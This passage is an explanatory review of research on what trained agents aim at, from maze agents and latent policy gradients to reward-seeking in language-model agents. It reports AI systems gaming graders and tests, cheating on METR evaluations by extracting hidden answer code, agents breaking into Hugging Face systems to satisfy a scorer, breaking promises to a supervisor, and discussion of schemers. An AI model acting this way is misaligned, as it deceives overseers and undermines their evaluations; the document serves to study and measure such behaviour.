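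Going up is rarely useful when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner. In 1,000 smaller mazes of this kind, switching off the "up" channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. So the channel does push the mouse upwards, which is often the wrong way in these mazes.

These results suggest that the mouse collected nearly all the available reward in training, and that the bias determined what it did where training gave no guidance. They support Turner's claim that the network has no single simple goal, but they don't show that the mouse followed the bias at the expense of reward in the training mazes. However, the sample includes only forks with a strongly active channel, and the forks in training-like mazes were closer to the cheese on average.

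The view that bias only breaks ties between policies with equal reward has another weakness. A network that memorised the best route through every training level would get at least as much reward as one with a general skill, so reward alone gives no reason to expect a mouse that can solve new mazes. Bias can also reduce reward during training, as in Elliott and colleagues' gridworld, where simpler, lower-reward policies appeared first.

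Langosco and colleagues found that training with cheese in a larger region near the corner made the mouse reach randomly placed cheese more often, but the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues analysed 13 networks, trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. In all of them, the mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was further from the corner.

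In a footnote, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers what it calls "a wild guess" about the cause. The mouse may have learned to go to the corner early in training and then gradually learned to go to the cheese, without completely losing the old habit. Nobody tested this guess on the mouse, but a later project trained agents on one goal and then another to see what remained of the first.

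### Crosses, rings and 298 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether we can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history. They used mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, each containing a goal object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

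One agent trained on each of the 12 goals. Copies of all 12 agents then trained further, each on one of the eight red or black goals, giving 96 agents with two stages of training. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that, in at least one stage, also contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. This brought the total to 298 agents.

In the test mazes, each agent could reach either of two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

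For many of these pairs, the training rewards don't determine which object the agent should prefer. If an agent has trained only on red crosses, for example, the training-compatible set includes goals that favour a blue cross over a red ring and goals that favour the reverse. The agent's choice therefore shows whether it is biased towards shape or colour.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been haphazard. To check for consistency, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, as chess ratings score players. The difference between two scores gives the odds of choosing one object over the other. If an agent chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, it should choose A over C at 6 to 1.

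Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, excluding pairs where the agent had almost no preference. An agent's 276 sets of choices therefore mostly reduce to a single ranking, although this doesn't show how the ranking came about.

### What the agents preferred

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence of all. Black had the weakest influence on average, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Earlier research had found that image-processing networks of this kind tend to classify objects by shape.

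In the yellow-gem experiment, by contrast, colour mattered more than shape. Both results may be right, because individual features differ so much. One of Brown and Young's agents, trained on a red cross, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Another, trained on a red diamond, strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Such a network may respond only weakly to a thin diagonal line, though nobody has tested the two sets of objects together.

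Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. In general, agents preferred a feature that appeared only in their first goal much more than agents whose training was the same except that it never included that feature. Agents trained on more features also pursued a wider range of objects.

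When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a different red shape and then on a red cross strongly preferred red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already succeed in the second stage by going to anything red, so it learned little about the new shape. Psychologists call this effect *blocking* in animal conditioning.

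The order of training matters if the goals share a feature. The cross often ended up with a much lower score when it appeared in the second goal than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed *latent policy gradients*. The method replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

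1. A fixed table, the *saliency matrix*, converts the ten latent variables into a value for each of the ten colours and shapes. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
2. When two objects are available, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to e raised to its value. Reaching neither object counts as a third option with a value of 0.
3. For a training stage with one goal object and no distractor, the chance of reaching it is p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The method adjusts the latent variables by 100 steps of gradient ascent to increase p plus an entropy bonus with temperature τ.
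4. If there is a second stage, the simulation continues from the latent variables that the first one produced.

At each step, the latent variables change by

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × (a direction fixed by the goal's features)

The change becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ, so each stage moves the latent variables in one direction until the goal object has that value. Setting τ = 0.698 fits the agents' choices best and gives a final value of 1.43 and a 0.81 probability of reaching the goal. This τ describes how effective the agents were and is separate from the much smaller entropy bonus used in their training.

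The saliency matrix determines how the increase in value is divided among features. Brown and Young use it to calculate the similarity between every pair of features, and between each feature and itself. A feature's similarity to itself, which measures how quickly agents learn to value it, is 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Training on an object raises each feature's value in proportion to its total similarity to the object's colour and shape.

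For a red cross, the cross shape has a total similarity of 8.5 and red has 4.1, so the shape receives two thirds of the increase. For a red diamond, red receives 56% and the diamond shape 44%. This agrees with the preferences of the two agents described above, one for crosses over red objects and the other for red objects over diamonds.

Continuing the same calculation through a second stage reproduces the effects of earlier training. The table shows the resulting values if every feature starts at 0 and each stage runs until the goal object's value reaches 1.43.

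| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.97 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent gives a red cross a value of 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to red, so the cross ends up at 0.36. The diamond keeps nearly all its value because nothing in the second stage gives the agent a reason to avoid diamonds. If the order is reversed, the cross gets its full share of the value first and keeps most of it.

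A distractor changes this because it competes with the goal. The simulated training raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the distractor's.

Similarities between different features also explain some preferences for things an agent never saw in training. No agent trained on filled circles, but their similarity to diamonds is 1.3, so an agent trained on diamonds should value circles too. Rings and diamonds have a similarity of −1.2, so training on one lowers how much an agent values the other.

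### How well the predictions work

The method has 57 adjustable settings, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young chose them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choices. They compared the result with simpler versions of the model and with feature values fitted directly to each agent's choices. No prediction based on adding feature values can beat these fitted values.

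| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Treats all features as unrelated | 0.177 |
| Uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent | 0.125 |

Latent policy gradients closes 89% of the gap between guessing and the best possible result for a model of this kind. The error is only slightly higher, at 0.153, for agents that were not used to choose the settings. When Brown and Young chose the settings using only agents with one stage of training, the error for agents with two stages was 0.185, about half the error from guessing. This is a stronger test because the model had never been fitted to an agent with a second goal.

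The model correctly identified the preferred object 87.7% of the time, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. So part of the model's success comes from predicting how often an agent reaches either object.

The comparison also shows that the order of training matters less overall than the most striking examples suggest. A model that leaves out order does almost as well, although one that leaves out the first stage does much worse. Brown and Young say their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

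A model that sums separate values for colour and shape works well here partly because the objects were built from a colour and a shape. It could not describe an agent that wanted red crosses but disliked other red objects and other crosses. When each of the 24 objects has its own value for each agent, the error falls to 0.092, so the agents have some preferences that no sum of feature values can describe.

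Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't separate the effect of its training history from chance, though having many agents with similar histories partly makes up for this. They hope to predict how several stages of training shape the most advanced AI systems, but so far they have tested the method only in mazes, on one kind of network and one learning algorithm, with at most two stages of training.

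## Language-model agents: completing the task or getting the reward

Researchers could find out what the game-playing agents were heading for by moving the coin or the cheese. That is harder with a language-model agent, which writes text, runs code and uses other software. Developers often train such agents on programming tasks, in which the model writes a program, an automatic *grader* runs tests on it, and the model earns reward if the tests pass. Usually they pass because the program works, so researchers can't tell from the training record whether the model was aiming at a working program or at the reward.

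An agent can earn reward without completing the task, as when a broken program passes faulty tests. A good answer can also earn no reward, as when the models trained to reason briefly left out formatting tags. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) uses such cases to define a *reward optimiser* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The definition covers only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner argued that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents whose main aim is reward.

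### What an update does with the reward

His argument concerns policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each action changes the policy's weights by

η × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where η is the step size, G is the return that followed the action, and the last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The return only scales the update. The policy doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to predict reward or care about it.

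Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its updates. But training has never reinforced acting to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would try to press it.

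Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, which would press the button if that gave more reward. Turner argues that these proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent does. Suppose binning rubbish gives a reward of 1 and pressing the button gives 10. If a policy with one score per action has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button on each attempt, the average update to the button's score is 250,000 times smaller than if both actions were equally likely. The robot has about a 0.1% chance of pressing the button even once in 1,000 attempts. Turner adds that a robot that already aims to clear rubbish, and understands what the button does, would avoid it because pressing it could replace that aim.

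Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. Several aims can therefore do equally well in training, as in CoinRun, and seeking reward is only one of them. This is his reply to the common objection that selecting for high reward should produce agents that aim at reward. He also cites evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

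Turner later limited the post's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't learn to predict their environment. He had already conceded in the original that training on many different tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because reward is common to all of them, while skill at any one task is reinforced only on that task. He also acknowledged that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Today's language-model agents, now the most important case, start from pretrained models and are trained on many tasks, so the argument is weakest for them.

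### An agent that can predict its grader

In the leading reply to Turner's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select for this reward-seeking behaviour over time.

Suppose the tests for 20 out of 1,000 programming tasks contain a mistake. An agent that always writes what the user wanted passes 980 tasks, while an agent that writes whatever the tests will accept passes all 1,000. This 2% difference could matter, because an equally small share of unusual levels made a large difference in CoinRun. Those levels pushed the agent towards the intended goal, but the faulty tests push it towards writing whatever passes.

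Christiano argued that limited exploration would leave an agent aiming at the task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, was less sure, because an agent might settle on task completion early, while it still coincides with reward, and later avoid trying anything that would change its aim. Regularisation could also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task completion diverge only in rare cases, such as when the agent seizes control of its own reward. He found it less plausible if small differences are always present, because an agent can nearly always gain a little reward by working out what its grader will like.

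The disagreement is therefore partly about training data. Turner's view fits best when graders are accurate and the agent can't reach the exceptions. Christiano's fits best when graders often make mistakes that the agent can foresee, which seems closer to the situation with human raters and hastily written tests.

Turner says that at a talk he attended, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argued that trained policies will by default maximise reward, even in situations unlike their training, and cited work on how advanced agents might interfere with the way they receive reward. According to Turner, Bengio later seemed to qualify this claim.

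### Aims that tie in training

Several different motives could lead a policy to earn high reward in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a way to compare them, which is to work out what actions each motive would lead to and how much those actions would help the motive keep its influence over the finished system. The more they would help, the "fitter" the motive.

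Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, describes three families of motives that can all reach roughly the maximum:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected by training, or at something close to that, such as reward.
- *Schemers* have some other long-term aim and behave well in training because being selected would give them the power to pursue it.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. They might include flattering the user or writing in the expected answers to known tests.

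The best versions of these can't be told apart by their training record. Which one appears depends on inductive bias, or what the essay calls "implicit priors". Fitness-seekers and schemers both have one simple aim that covers every task, which might favour them over kludges. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term aim. If it always does during training, this extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does and may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is an argument about what seems likely, and no experiment supports it yet. The essay also says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

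A fitness-seeker could aim at high reward for the whole episode, a high return for each action, or being deployed. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, so the first two aims lead to the same behaviour.

Redwood Research suggests using an *honest test* to tell some of these aims apart. In a sealed environment, developers offer the system real control over its own training process, including the ability to set its reward to the maximum. They tell it truthfully what the consequences would be, including that they may refuse to deploy a system that does this. The table shows what each idealised agent should do if it believes them.

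| Attributed goal | In training | In the honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Earns high reward | Takes the maximum reward |
| Being deployed | Earns high reward | Declines, to avoid removal |
| Long-term power | Earns high reward | Declines, to avoid removal |
| The intended task | Earns high reward if the grader is accurate | Declines, because this isn't the task |

Taking the reward is strong evidence that an agent aims at reward, but an agent that declines could have any of the other three aims, or it may not trust the offer. Redwood Research also warns that developers who keep training until no agent takes the reward may select for agents that aim to be deployed.

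Real systems will probably have mixed motives, as the maze mouse did. A slight interest in long-term power would rarely change the result of a fair test, because the immediate reward would outweigh it. That interest could matter much more where the agent can act on it while losing almost no reward.

### Agents that fool the scorer

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for getting a high score by exploiting the scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism, as distinct from badly specified goals. In its comparisons, which include the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning after pretraining is associated with substantially higher rates of reward hacking on identical tasks.

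Cheating of this kind can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

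| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first row comes closest to measuring whether the model completed the task as intended, and the last to measuring whether it got the score. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. Even the first is an imperfect measure of ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the same task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

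METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Redwood Research has a similar worry about honest tests.

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and one Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), they concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, within four hours the agents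 had a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

The agents already had a way to cheat, so they put most of that effort into the score and very little into the tasks. By Turner's test, this looks like choosing reward over task completion. However, the investigators inferred the motive from records of what the agents did and wrote. The incident also took place in an evaluation, so "reward" here means a score the agents were trying to get, whether or not anyone would have used it to train them.

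A model that cheats might have learned a few narrow tricks, or it might aim to satisfy whatever grades it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in its test environment, visible hacking appeared only once a model also showed measurable signs of modelling the evaluator and how to exploit it. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen these signs, while safety behaviour partly kept them from turning into cheating. So a model may have learned how to fool its grader without doing so, and counting instances of cheating would miss this.

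### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers need a language-model equivalent of moving the coin to tell whether a model has learned a few tricks or has a general aim of getting reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) keeps the task the same and changes what the model believes the grader rewards. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which such beliefs cause the model's behaviour.

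Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages describing a world in which, say, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the tested model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences. If each copy writes code in the style the grader prefers in its documents, its belief about the grader must outweigh its belief about users.

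The documents have to describe opposing preferences because, in early trials where they described only one party's wishes, models assumed that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that wrote in the grader's preferred style in those trials might therefore have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That explanation is reasonable, but the check was still not a complete success.

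They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage, they trained 36 separate copies to cover six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and both directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the pull towards the grader grew during the run, though the growth was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. When the documents gave opposing preferences to two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

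### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment, about honesty, because using the wrong style of quotation mark harms nobody. The agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
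|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs changes the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. The late model does what the grader favours in both columns, so a general tendency towards dishonesty can't explain the result. A second test, in which the agent could gain by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

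Completing the task plays a different role in this experiment than in Turner's test, where it is what the designer wants and reward is the competing goal. Here the developers want honesty, and an agent that completes the task even if it has to be dishonest is pursuing what it believes the grader rewards.

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that leadership demanded honesty hardly changed the rate when the grader was said to reward finishing. The rate fell substantially when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty in the second column therefore depended on a belief about grading, and might disappear if that belief changed.

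Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a habit of editing test files can't by itself explain why their coding style changed. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Monte MacDiarmid and others, in which rewarding models for unintended behaviour led to misalignment more generally.

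For language models, these results count against the strong version of Turner's claim. On the promise task, the late model behaves like a reward optimiser. But the evidence that the gap grew comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents might have made one party more believable than another, although that wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training. A model might also fail to recall the documents while it works, so a small gap doesn't prove that it isn't seeking reward.

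The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because a fitness-seeker and a schemer could produce the same table. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research thinks the misalignment in current systems increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, which it considers in many ways safer than scheming.

### Wrong moves that fit a wrong map

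All the tests so far infer an aim from behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes measuring how goal-directed a policy is by checking whether it is close to optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere. The corridor could have four such functions, each rewarding arrival in a different cell from 2 to 5. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always steps right is optimal for all four. One that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 is optimal for two, and one that never leaves cell 1 is optimal for none. This ranking seems sensible, but the agent that always steps right scores highest because it fits four different goals, so its score doesn't show which of them to attribute to it.

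Mistakes are ambiguous too. An agent may miss a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it has misjudged where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to separate these explanations by looking inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They could check every move because they could calculate the optimal moves from each square.

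The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. It also fell as the walls became denser, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the layout of the problem rather than the look of particular maps.

The model also picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues then offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Both paths are optimal, so this preference doesn't count as a mistake when the model's moves are compared with the optimal policy.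 The share of optimal moves was even slightly higher with the key than without it.

They trained a *probe*, a small separate network that reads information from the model's internal activity, to find where the model represented itself and the goal. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its estimates of those two positions were off by less than two squares on average. This gave them a second map, decoded from the model, on which they could calculate the optimal moves again.

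If the goal is straight up but the decoded map puts it up and one square to the left, a step left is a mistake on the real grid but optimal on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on its decoded map. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in the mazes without loops. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

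Some of those matches must be luck, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a wrong move can easily fit a wrong map. Overall, the decoded map accounts for 82.5% of the model's moves, compared with about 87% for the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to choosing a single most likely position when the model's internal representation is imprecise. Allowing several candidate positions raised the decoded map's figure above the real grid's, though extra candidates also give each move more ways to count as optimal.

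Reading a map from the model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tried to test this by replacing parts of that activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in single layers at the positions where they had read the map didn't change the moves, so it remains unproven that the map affects what the model does.

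At two stages of the o3 run, Højmark and colleagues found that the model wrote about its grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model took such an action without having written about the grader. They also cite two findings from Anthropic's work on model internals. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The grid study included no such causal test. The result suggests that the model used its knowledge of the grader to earn part of its reward, though a schemer would use that knowledge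 too.
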